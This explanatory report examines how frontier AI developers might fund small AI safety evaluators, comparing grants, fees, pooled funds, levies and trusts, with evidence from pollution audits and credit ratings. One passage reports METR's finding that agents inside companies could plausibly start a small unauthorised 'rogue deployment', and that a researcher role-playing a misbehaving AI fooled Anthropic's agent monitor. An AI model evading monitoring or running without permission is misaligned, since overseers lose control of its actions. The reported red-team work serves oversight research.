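# Funding and equipping small AI safety bodies through partnerships with frontier developers

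## What small AI safety bodies lack and what a developer could supply

In a partnership between a frontier developer and a small safety body, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, gives or lends resources to a much smaller organisation that examines the risks of those models. The resources can be money, computing power, access to models, staff time or office space. The difficulty is that the recipient may also test the developer's models or judge its safety practices. Interest in such partnerships rose sharply in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. A month later, CNBC reported that nobody had settled who should pay such evaluators, how much they should see or whom they should report to.

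Several kinds of organisation examine advanced AI models. Regulators have legal powers. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. AI safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are government bodies that test and study models, usually without the power to compel or fine anyone. Non-profit evaluators include METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, and SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology. Small commercial evaluators include Vals AI, a startup that measures how models perform on the tasks of particular industries. Andrew Freedman, head of the policy non-profit Fathom, estimates in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the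 whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

These bodies already supply one another with money and software. METR lists the UK institute among its donors and earns a small part of its income from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office. At least one government unit uses software that METR wrote for running large numbers of tests. A developer is therefore one of several possible suppliers, and much of what follows depends on which needs only a developer can meet.

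### The size of the gap

METR's finances show the gap between small safety bodies and developers, as long as annual income is kept separate from pledges. Its tax filing for 2024 shows contributions of $13.6 million. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million, raised over six months, according to CNBC. The first figure is one year's income, while METR may receive and spend the pledged money over several years. Comparing pledges with annual income can be misleading even within a single year. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) put its share of a $38 million philanthropic commitment at about $17 million, more than all the contributions METR reported for that year.

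METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) is a better guide to yearly need. In it, METR told donors that each of its three main lines of work (measuring capabilities, assessing risk and studying how to monitor AI agents) could use about $5 million in 2026. That comes to about $15 million for the year, excluding smaller projects, and at that rate $71 million would last between four and five years. METR will presumably spend it faster, since it wants to grow.

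The closest equivalent figure on the developers' side is a year's pay. Antena 3's *Cât câștigă, în medie, un angajat OpenAI. Sumele sunt uluitoare*, a Romanian summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that OpenAI had about 4,000 employees in 2025 and that their stock awards averaged $1.5 million each. That is roughly $6 billion before salaries, or some 440 times METR's contributions in 2024, although stock is not cash and the figures are for different years. The gap in headcount is smaller. METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026, so OpenAI's 2025 workforce was at least 80 times as large. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, puts the cost of one Anthropic employee at more than $100,000 a month. At that rate, METR's entire 2024 contributions would have paid for about eleven employees for a year.

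Vals AI grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Investors want a return on that money, so it should not be counted with donations, but it means some evaluators can grow by selling a service.

None of these ratios applies to UK AISI, CAISI or the European AI Office, which are publicly funded and have different problems. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that most people working on independent auditing in the United States assume that bureaucracy would make a government evaluator too slow and that politics would interfere with its staffing and funding. American states have gone further than Congress in legislating for continuing oversight, but they start with even smaller budgets.

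### Specialist staff

Small safety bodies can be short of staff even when they can raise money, as METR's recruiting shows. Beth Barnes, who founded METR after leaving OpenAI, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that its problem was talent rather than money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, which reports the interview, adds that METR had around 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. In a fuller summary by the Chinese finance site 金融界, *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), Barnes said that METR could raise the funds it needed and would ideally be many times larger. Governments, companies and religious groups had asked for its help.

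Her account needs qualifying because METR seems to roughly match the top AI companies on base pay but, as a non-profit, has no stock to offer. METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top companies. Finance.ua's *Какие зарплаты получают ІТ-специалисты, работающие в Anthropic*, which summarises Business Insider's reading of US visa filings, gives a range from about $134,000 to $1.38 million for Anthropic's technical staff, with only two salaries singled out as above $1 million. But the average stock award at OpenAI in 2025 was about three times METR's highest advertised salary. So METR can pay for the posts it advertises and still struggles to fill them, but a larger offer might fill them.

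Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of the skills involved, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions that auditors must ask. New laws would increase demand for these people. A bill before the Massachusetts legislature in November 2026 would require an annual compliance audit of each covered company and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months.

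Philanthropies and governments can pay for salaries and training, though training takes time. Another institute or a developer could lend a specialist, but only a developer has the engineers who built its internal systems and can explain how they work. Lending does not increase the total number of experts, however, and an employee lent by a developer may still hold stock in the company being examined. Hiring people without such ties is not easy either. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and has worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise has probably already crossed paths with the companies.

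### Computing power

An evaluator rents hardware for experiments and pays for each query to a model, usually by the token (a fragment of text). The costs rise quickly when it tests an AI agent that works for hours. In one METR experiment, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 per run available to each for computing and operating costs.

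Anyone with money, such as a foundation, a government or a cloud company, can meet most of this need, but developers can meet it on a larger scale. In October 2026 eleven technology companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing to the Genesis Mission, a US government programme that applies AI to science. According to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*, OpenAI promised $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each. The recipients are federal science agencies, not safety bodies, so the pledges show only what developers are able to lend. OpenAI's promise is nominally almost three times METR's $71 million, but the two sums are not directly comparable. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* reports that the companies pledged credits and tools instead of cash, and that the White House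 gave neither a delivery period nor a valuation method. A credit at list price probably costs the issuing company much less than its face value.

Control over computing matters as much as the amount. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects, distinguishing control over a test's design from control over the infrastructure it needs, meaning computing, data, funding and model access. They count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, because the donor cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period, but a provider's credits as only partly so. In their cases, evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small and the classifications rely on published documents, but the finding gives a small body a reason to prefer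 $1 million in cash to $1 million in credits, even if it would spend the cash on the same computing.

### Access to unreleased models

Small AI safety bodies cannot use grant money to buy access to an unreleased model. Only the developer can provide that access, even when a law requires it, and the same is true of access to the developer's internal monitoring systems and records of how staff use AI agents. Outsiders would still need this access if developers published more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that many of the key details are confidential, often for good reason, and take expert judgement to interpret, which is why other industries rely on auditors who read private material and publish conclusions.

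METR's *Progress Report* (2026) illustrates what such access yields. For a risk assessment published in May 2026, METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and received non-public information about how the companies used them. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. One METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, which produced findings unavailable to anyone outside the company. With modest effort, the researcher managed to disable or fool the software that monitors Anthropic's agents, but METR noted that the software would have caught the attempt almost at once if it had also covered the researcher's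 notes and brainstorming.

Evaluators also need enough time with a model. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the model Astra before release and that it received four, NPR reports. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, says that at least 20 business days are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another non-profit that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. Giving them more time would cost a developer no money, though it could delay a launch.

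Another institute can share its access, but tends to do so unevenly. Adan and colleagues also studied three joint testing exercises by an international network of AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute progressed from annotating data to designing tasks, but there is no published record of it running a model. The same study cites the European AI Office as an example of a body that, despite its legal powers, ran tests others had designed.

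### Secure facilities

An evaluator with access to unreleased models becomes a target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents involving outside attackers. In one, in March 2026, the attackers stole a key that let them run public models. METR investigated with its security consultants and believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. The theft of a key to an unreleased model would have been far more serious. METR's premises raise a related problem, because it has disclosed that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some staff of AI companies.

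Philanthropic money can pay for locked rooms, separate networks and consultants, and a government institute could share its secure premises. Only the developer can provide a desk inside its own building, connected to systems that it will not let anyone reach from outside. This arrangement protects the company's secrets well but the evaluator's less well, because notes and messages written there may be stored on the company's machines.

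### Legal and administrative help

Evaluators have no common rules for how they work with AI companies or what their reports must contain, so a small body negotiates much of this case by case. It needs a lawyer to read confidentiality clauses, someone to run its conflict-of-interest policy, and people to handle payroll and hiring. Donors can pay for nearly all of this. METR partly credits its donors for recent hires in operations and policy, including an experienced chief operating officer. Governments can offer legal protection, and with shared standards such as AEF-1, each body does not have to invent its own terms.

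A developer's lawyers are a poor source of legal help for a small safety body, because they act for the other party to the contract. But only the developer can promise not to sue researchers, or cut off their access, for probing its models in good faith. Adan and colleagues note that researchers face both risks and that some scholars have called for a "safe harbour" to protect them.

### The basic case for and against

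Supporters of pairing can argue that it is faster than legislation, because a developer can open a model or issue credits by its own decision. Irwin judges that the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require independent audits of the largest AI companies, is unlikely to pass in the current session. Supporters can also argue that the people who know the systems best work for the companies that build them. A third argument is the polluter-pays principle, a rule from environmental policy under which whoever creates a hazard bears the cost of controlling it. On that view, it is odd for charities to pay for checks on the products of some of the world's richest companies. Barnes has made the related point that a rational society would put a larger share of AI investment into governance, evaluation and risk research. But the principle concerns who should pay, not who should choose the examiner,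 and it supports a levy (a payment that the law requires of every regulated company) at least as well as it supports a voluntary gift.

The objection to developer support is that it makes evaluators dependent on the companies they evaluate. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in his interview with CNBC whether an auditor would lose business after an unfavourable report. Freedman warned that evaluators who rely on the large companies for revenue have a reason to start approving whatever they see. An evaluator can soften a finding without any bribe or threat, simply because it expects the developer to be displeased. Refusing developers' money does not remove the problem. METR takes no funding from AI companies but uses their unreleased models and large amounts of free computing, and it has disclosed that this gives it an incentive to keep relations cordial.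 The work therefore involves some dependence, and developer funding adds to it. An evaluator that loses model access after a harsh report can still pay its staff and study released models, but one that also relies on the developer for salaries may have to close.

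## Choosing how the money reaches the small body

A developer's money can reach a small safety body as a direct grant, as a fee for an evaluation, or through a fund with several donors, a trust or a compulsory levy. The small body can also refuse the money and rely on philanthropy. These routes differ in who picks the recipient, who sets the amount and who can stop paying. The differences matter most when the recipient publishes a finding that damages the developer.

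After such a finding, a levy or philanthropy from donors with no stake in the company leaves the recipient's income intact. A trust does the same until the money already in it runs out. A pooled fund protects the recipient if one donor is angry, but not if all of them are. With a grant or a fee, the recipient normally still gets the money already due to it but may lose the next payment.

| Route | Who chooses the recipient | Who sets the amount | Who can stop payment | What the developer gets |
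|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct grant | The developer | The developer | The developer, at renewal | Work on the risks it cares about |
| Fee | The developer | The developer and the evaluator, by negotiation | The developer, by hiring someone else next time | A test of its own model that it can cite |
| Pooled fund | The fund's managers | The donors set the total, the managers each grant | The managers; the donors can only decline to refill the fund | Research and tools that all the donors can use |
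| Irrevocable trust | The developer, once, when it writes the trust's purpose | The developer | Trustees control money already paid in; the developer controls new money | A lasting outside reviewer |
| Compulsory levy | The legislature | The legislature or a regulator | The legislature | Assurance that its rivals pay too |
| Refusal | Philanthropic donors | Philanthropic donors | Philanthropic donors | Findings that outsiders are more likely to believe |

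### Grants from one developer

In 2024 Anthropic invited outside organisations to propose new tests of AI models and offered to fund the best ones. *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations* gave high priority to tests for Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, the tiers in its safety policy that determine which precautions a model needs. Applicants could propose tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, or do AI research by itself. Anthropic also wanted tens of thousands of difficult science questions and large trials comparing how people perform with and without a model's help. Anthropic's staff chose among the proposals and offered to advise the winners on design. The announcement gave no budget.

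Anthropic's funding terms resembled a purchase more than a gift. According to The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools*, successful applicants would spend a few weeks on a pilot, after which Anthropic would either expand the project or sign a letter of intent to buy the finished product. Applicants could also distribute or sell their tests to governments, researchers and other AI companies, which would make a small body less dependent on any one buyer.

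It is hard to trace what came of Anthropic's call. *Our funding*, the research institute Epoch AI's list of its income sources, includes a "small pilot for new benchmark" (a standard set of test questions) for Anthropic in 2024. The date and format fit the call, but Epoch does not connect the pilot to it. Anthropic has since provided access as well as money, and by late 2026 it was giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's.

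A grant to build a test creates less of a conflict of interest than a grant to judge a model, because the recipient delivers only the test, and any bad result comes later from whoever uses it. The developer mostly influences which subjects are studied. A body that depends on grants like Anthropic's will study the risks named in Anthropic's policy, and its staff may have no paid time for risks the policy leaves out.

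If the recipient publishes something damaging, perhaps in a separate project, the developer can decline to renew the grant. The developer can reduce this power over the recipient by paying for several years in advance and giving up any right to reclaim the money. Its power also depends on how much of the recipient's budget the grant provides. A grant of $500,000 would be about 3% of the $15 million that METR wanted for its main lines of work in 2026, but half the income of a body that receives $1 million a year.

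### Fees for a commissioned evaluation

A developer that wants an outside opinion on a particular model can hire an evaluator. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to compensate all its outside assessors with direct payment, credits towards using its models, or both. Some assessors decline. OpenAI also said that no payment depends on the results.

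That promise removes the crudest incentive, a larger payment for a favourable report, but OpenAI still decides who gets the next contract. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that an assessor can come to rely on regular work from a single company. They add that, according to research on financial auditing, such incentives push findings towards what management wants to hear. Having more customers helps, but there are few frontier developers, and an evaluator with five customers paying equal amounts would still lose a fifth of its income if one left.

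A damaging finding may also never reach the public. OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts, which require an assessor to submit its work for written approval before publishing anything. A model's outputs are confidential until the model is released. OpenAI describes the review as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause does not limit the grounds on which the company can refuse approval. In practice, the company has let several assessors publish, including METR on GPT-5 and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, on the model o1. Still, if an evaluator's harshest finding stays private, the developer may keep hiring it for that reason rather than for the quality of its work.

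Fees have an advantage over grants for a small body that wants to grow, because they can rise with the amount of work and the evaluator does not have to persuade a donor that the work is worth doing. By paying a fee, the developer gets a result in time for a launch and can cite it in the model's system card, the document describing how it tested the model. But an evaluator that hopes to be hired again has a reason to avoid findings that would delay the launch.

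### A fund with several donors

Pooling separates the donor from the choice of recipient. One pooled fund, the AI Safety Fund, began in October 2023 and has raised more than $10 million. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists the fund's corporate donors as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which founded the Forum, an industry association for work on AI safety. The philanthropic donors include the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

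The fund has made two rounds of grants, the first opening in April 2024. Late that year it asked for further proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals. They had received more than $5 million in total, an average of at least $450,000 each. Apollo Research received money to build software that detects scheming, in which an AI agent secretly pursues aims of its own. SecureBio received money to test whether agents could carry out tasks that might enable large-scale harm. Other grants went to universities, including Toronto and Morgan State.

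The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed the fund at first. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum, an association whose founding members are the four corporate donors, took over. The change does not show that the companies steer the grants, and Frontier Model Forum describes the selection as rigorous. But the main reason to pool money is to separate donors from managers, and here that separation depended on one administrator staying open. A new fund could name a successor in its founding documents. UK AISI's Alignment Project avoids the problem by having a government body run a fund to which companies also contribute.

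Developers that pay into a pooled fund can gain tests for their own models. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that SecureBio wrote with the fund's support to measure whether a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use it. OpenAI lists the test among the outside evaluations it arranged for GPT-5, so at least one donor has used a tool it helped pay for. Another recipient, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats.

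In a separate project, the Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, are paying for a laboratory study of whether AI helps novices carry out a biological procedure. Independent experts in biosafety and national security review the results, and their review determines whether and when the results are published, so a developer embarrassed by the findings would have no direct veto. The experts could still withhold the findings as too dangerous to publish, and outsiders might struggle to tell whether that was the real reason.

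If a recipient of the AI Safety Fund publishes something damaging about one donor, that donor cannot cancel the grant on its own. But it can refuse to contribute again, or use its position in the Forum to argue against the recipient. The larger problem is that the fund is small and appears to be running out of money. The Forum plans to spend what remains on narrowly defined research projects, and its December 2025 announcement mentioned no new contributions. The fund may have raised less in total since 2023 than METR said it could use on its three main lines of work in 2026. Project grants also do little to cover an evaluator's rent, legal costs or reserves, and the evaluator needs that money most after a quarrel with a developer.

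### A proposed fund for assessments

The AI Safety Fund supports research and tools. Koivula and Tlaie propose a larger fund that would pay for assessments of companies' models. The Frontier Model Forum could start it by bringing its founding members together and providing the first money, perhaps by expanding the AI Safety Fund. An independent non-profit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so a developer could not pick a lenient assessor or dismiss a strict one.

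Several of the other rules also cover what happens after a damaging finding. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. An assessor would have to stop examining a company after a set period, which would limit how close the two could become. The fund's managers would also have considerable power, because they would define who qualifies as an independent assessor and which evaluation methods the fund accepts. A new organisation with an unusual method might find it harder to enter the field than it does now, when it only needs to convince one customer or donor.

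Each company would contribute in proportion to its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie suggest 0.05% as an example, or $500,000 for every $1 billion. In 2025 the leading companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would contribute about $10 million to $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie note that this is similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors.

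Spending has since risen sharply. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year. At the same rate, the four would owe about $363 million between them:

$$0.0005 \times \$725\ \text{billion} = \$362.5\ \text{million}$$

That is roughly five times METR's $71 million in pledges. The fund would actually receive less, because the $725 billion includes warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and other things unrelated to general-purpose AI. If half of it counted, the fund would receive about $181 million a year. Even that might be more than the field could spend well at first, because few people can do the work.

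The formula also has a gap, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among those four companies. A developer that rents its computing from a cloud company may report little capital spending and so owe little, however capable its models are. The fund could also count rent, but it would then have to avoid charging both the cloud company and its customer for the same machines.

A voluntary fund also depends on developers staying in it. A company could leave after a harsh assessment, and one that never joined would still benefit from public trust in the industry. Koivula and Tlaie cite the Meridian Institute's role in the AI Safety Fund as a precedent for independent management, but Meridian had announced its closure the month before they published.

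### A compulsory levy

A law can remove the option of leaving. Under Article 43 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, the largest platforms and search engines pay the European Commission an annual fee towards the cost of supervising them. The fee cannot exceed 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income. Koivula and Tlaie suggest the same percentage, but of a different amount. A cap based on net income would let an AI developer that was losing money pay nothing, even if it was spending heavily on new models. Capital spending is a better measure of how fast a company is building.

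A platform still owes the fee after the Commission has found against it, so the supervisor's income does not depend on the platform's goodwill. The legislature decides who receives the money and by what formula, and the platform gets no special credit for paying. But unlike a voluntary donor, it has a guarantee that its competitors carry the same cost.

The drawbacks of a levy are political. It needs a law, and the FRONTIER Act's poor prospects suggest that Congress would be slow to pass one. Legislatures can also cut a levy, and developers can lobby them to do so, although this is slower and more public than cancelling a contract. The money normally goes to a public authority, so a non-profit such as METR would receive it only through a grant or contract, and would then have to worry about displeasing the authority rather than developers. For a regulator, however, a levy may be the only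 practical way to take money from developers, because the law often restricts gifts.

### An irrevocable trust

With a trust, the developer gives the money away before anyone knows what the recipient will find. The best-documented example is Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of experts that makes binding decisions about particular posts on the company's social media platforms and recommends changes to its policies. The board judges the company that pays for it, though it does not examine AI safety. Facebook, as Meta was then called, reported in *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019) that it had committed $130 million to a trust and expected the money to last about six years.

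Meta added money sooner than that. Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022) reported a new three-year commitment of $50 million a year. The Oversight Board said at the time that Meta could not take the contribution back and that the trust could spend it only on the board. In 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years. In May 2026 it promised another $13 million to keep the board running through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*.

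Under the trust agreement (Oversight Board, 2025), Meta has given up its interest in the money. A professional trust company holds it and pays the board's operating company only when the individual trustees, who also serve as that company's managers, tell it to. Meta may exchange the trust's assets only for others that the trustees judge to be of equal value. So if the board publishes a damaging decision, Meta cannot withhold money already in the trust.

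Meta still has considerable power over the individual trustees. It appoints them for two years at first and then for three-year terms. It can tell a trustee to resign, without giving a reason, during the last six months of any term or the first twelve months of a renewed one. An amendment of December 2025 appears to have doubled the latter period. Meta can therefore remove a trustee during 18 months of a 36-month term. The agreement requires the trustees to protect the board's independent judgement, but a trustee who hopes to stay has a reason to consider Meta's reaction.

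The agreement also places no general duty on Meta to add money, which has turned out to be its weak point. In April 2025 the board sharply criticised Meta for "hastily" ending its fact-checking programme in the United States. In spring 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly that year, had signalled further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying afterwards. Staff expected more layoffs. The article's unnamed sources blamed shifting priorities and budget pressure, so the cuts are not evidence that Meta punished the board for its criticism. But a body that depends on top-ups is at risk whenever its funder's mood or strategy changes.

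Meta supplies the board with cases and policy questions as well as money. Platformer's sources said that the company had been sending fewer of these cases and questions. When the $13 million came through, the board's co-chair, Carozza, said in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta had renewed its commitment to refer difficult cases. An AI evaluator with a secure trust fund could also run short of work if the developer stopped giving it models to test.

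Platformer reported that one option under discussion was to break with Meta and have the trust create a new body to do similar work for other platforms. The trust's stated purpose is broad enough to allow this, but the trustees need Meta's consent to form a new company or move the trust's assets to another trust. The board would therefore probably need Meta's consent to break away.

A developer that wanted to do better could make one contribution large enough to last and let someone else appoint the trustees. A trust that spent 4% of its assets each year would need $375 million to provide $15 million annually, METR's figure for 2026. That is close to what the assessment fund's formula would raise in a single year from the four companies' planned spending. A cheaper option would be a reserve covering two or three years of costs, which would give a small body time to replace a donor but would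 not make it permanently independent.

### Refusing developers' money

METR refuses both fees from AI companies for risk assessments and gifts from the companies' staff. METR's *Why donate?* rules out donations made "by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies, so an employee cannot get round the rule by asking someone else to donate for them.

METR has tightened this policy over time. In an earlier fundraising post in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, its founder, Beth Barnes, said that METR was open to donations from individual employees of developers, except senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Outsiders can understand and check the stricter rule more easily. But METR loses some willing donors, because developers' employees are often wealthy and know better than most people why the work matters.

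METR's listed supporters include pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, two organisations that direct donors' money to charities. If a developer's employee gave to a fund like these and its managers then chose METR, the employee would not have directed the donation, but it is less clear whether it would still count as coming from the employee. A body that copies METR's policy should decide this in advance.

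METR found the refusal harder to sustain at first. Barnes wrote in the same post that a lack of funds was to some degree limiting its recruitment, because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. By the summer of 2026 she was saying that the constraint was talent, not money. METR's donors now include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, UK AISI and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation support both METR and the AI Safety Fund.

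With that many sources of income, METR could publish a damaging finding about any developer and still pay its staff. But donors to AI safety organisations tend to be worried about AI, and an evaluator might fear disappointing them with a reassuring result. This pressure is probably weaker than a customer's, since a foundation does not lose sales over an unwelcome report, but it is a reason to want donors who disagree with one another.

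Refusing developers' money does not protect a small body's access to them. On its website METR lists 22 risk assessments and model evaluations published between March 2023 and September 2026, and labels 19 of them as partnerships with companies. The other three had no company involvement and examined Chinese models. All three covered DeepSeek's models, and one also covered Alibaba's Qwen. METR could continue that kind of work if it fell out with every American developer, but it would lose access to unreleased models and to what happens inside the companies. At least one developer has tolerated criticism so far. In March 2026 METR published its account of how its researcher had got past Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents, and Anthropic later widened METR's access. But this is only one case, and Anthropic had publicly promised to welcome outside evaluators, so another developer might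 react differently.

METR's policy will not suit everyone. METR is well known and has years of published results, yet it still needed time to raise enough money. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. A new evaluator that turns down developers' money may have to stay very small until donors notice it. If it takes the money, a grant to build a tool is safer than a fee for an evaluation, and the evaluator should save part of the money for when the developer stops paying.

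## What other industries show about being paid by those one examines

AI evaluation is too new to show how much a developer's money changes what an evaluator reports. Older industries have had the same problem for decades, and researchers have measured some of the effects. Pollution auditors and credit rating agencies are often chosen and paid by the companies they examine. American drug companies must help pay for their regulator but cannot choose a different one. Boeing lent its own employees to help certify its aircraft.

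### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory hires and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative. Of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, mostly textile factories, 233 used the alternative in 2009 and 2010 and 240 stayed in the existing system.

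Under the new system the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central pool. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover proper measurements. Plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees, too little for this, so some of their auditors probably took no readings. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

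The colleges also checked some plants in the old system and found that 59% exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while auditors had reported only 7%. Many of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the rules. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were less likely to report compliance when the plant was not their customer. The improvement therefore did not come simply from recruiting more honest auditors.

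The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new system. This estimate is less secure than the one for false reports, because it depends partly on a few old-system plants with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11. The reductions came mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues connect this to the regulator's habit of saving closure and disconnection from the power supply for plants far above the limit.

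The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much the source of the money mattered. There is some evidence that checking auditors' work mattered a great deal. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, although the researchers had no randomised comparison for that change. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at plants in the old system. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. If a central pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants could look for a lenient one, and without checks an auditor could take a higher fee without reporting more accurately.

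Gujarat's old rules already barred an audit firm from examining the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. The auditors' behaviour suggests that compulsory rotation, which Koivula and Tlaie recommend for AI assessors, does little if the examined company picks the replacement.

More frequent examination was not enough either. In a parallel experiment, retired officials raised the number of government inspections from about two to about four a year per plant. In preliminary results from *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for the trial's funder, the regulator cited the plants for more violations, but their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection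 from a penalty.

The trial lasted only two years, and in a longer one the colleges might have begun colluding with the auditors. The researchers put the cost of the new system at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive. No other study described here randomly assigned who chose and paid the examiner, so the others are weaker evidence of cause and effect.

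### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. Investors used to pay for ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses the gap between these dates to study corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978 that both agencies had rated.

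While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave the same bonds lower ratings on average than Moody's did. The difference disappeared after S&P began charging issuers too. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category, which reduced the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points. Because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in companies' finances cannot easily explain the change. The published version of the study, *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012), adds that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality, where the temptation to please the issuer was greatest.

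The study covers one agency and one switch, and something else at S&P could have changed in 1974. The higher ratings may also have been more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same switches and finds that agencies paid by issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default. On that reading, S&P's earlier ratings were too harsh because it had too little information. Both findings can be true, since fees can pay for more analysis and also make an agency want to keep its customers.

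An examiner paid by someone else may be no stricter. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with three agencies that issuers pay, including S&P and Fitch. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. Investors have their own interest in a rating because they gain or lose when it changes. In the experiment in *Investor-Paid Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2020), raters paid by investors tended to favour their clients' positions. The bias was weaker when the rated company had sophisticated investors who were likely to scrutinise the rating.

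Adding a competing evaluator with a different source of funding may help more than changing who pays the existing one. S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk after Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, started covering the same companies (Xia, 2014, *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*). The equivalent in AI would be for an evaluator that refuses developers' fees, such as METR, to test some of the same models as evaluators that accept them.

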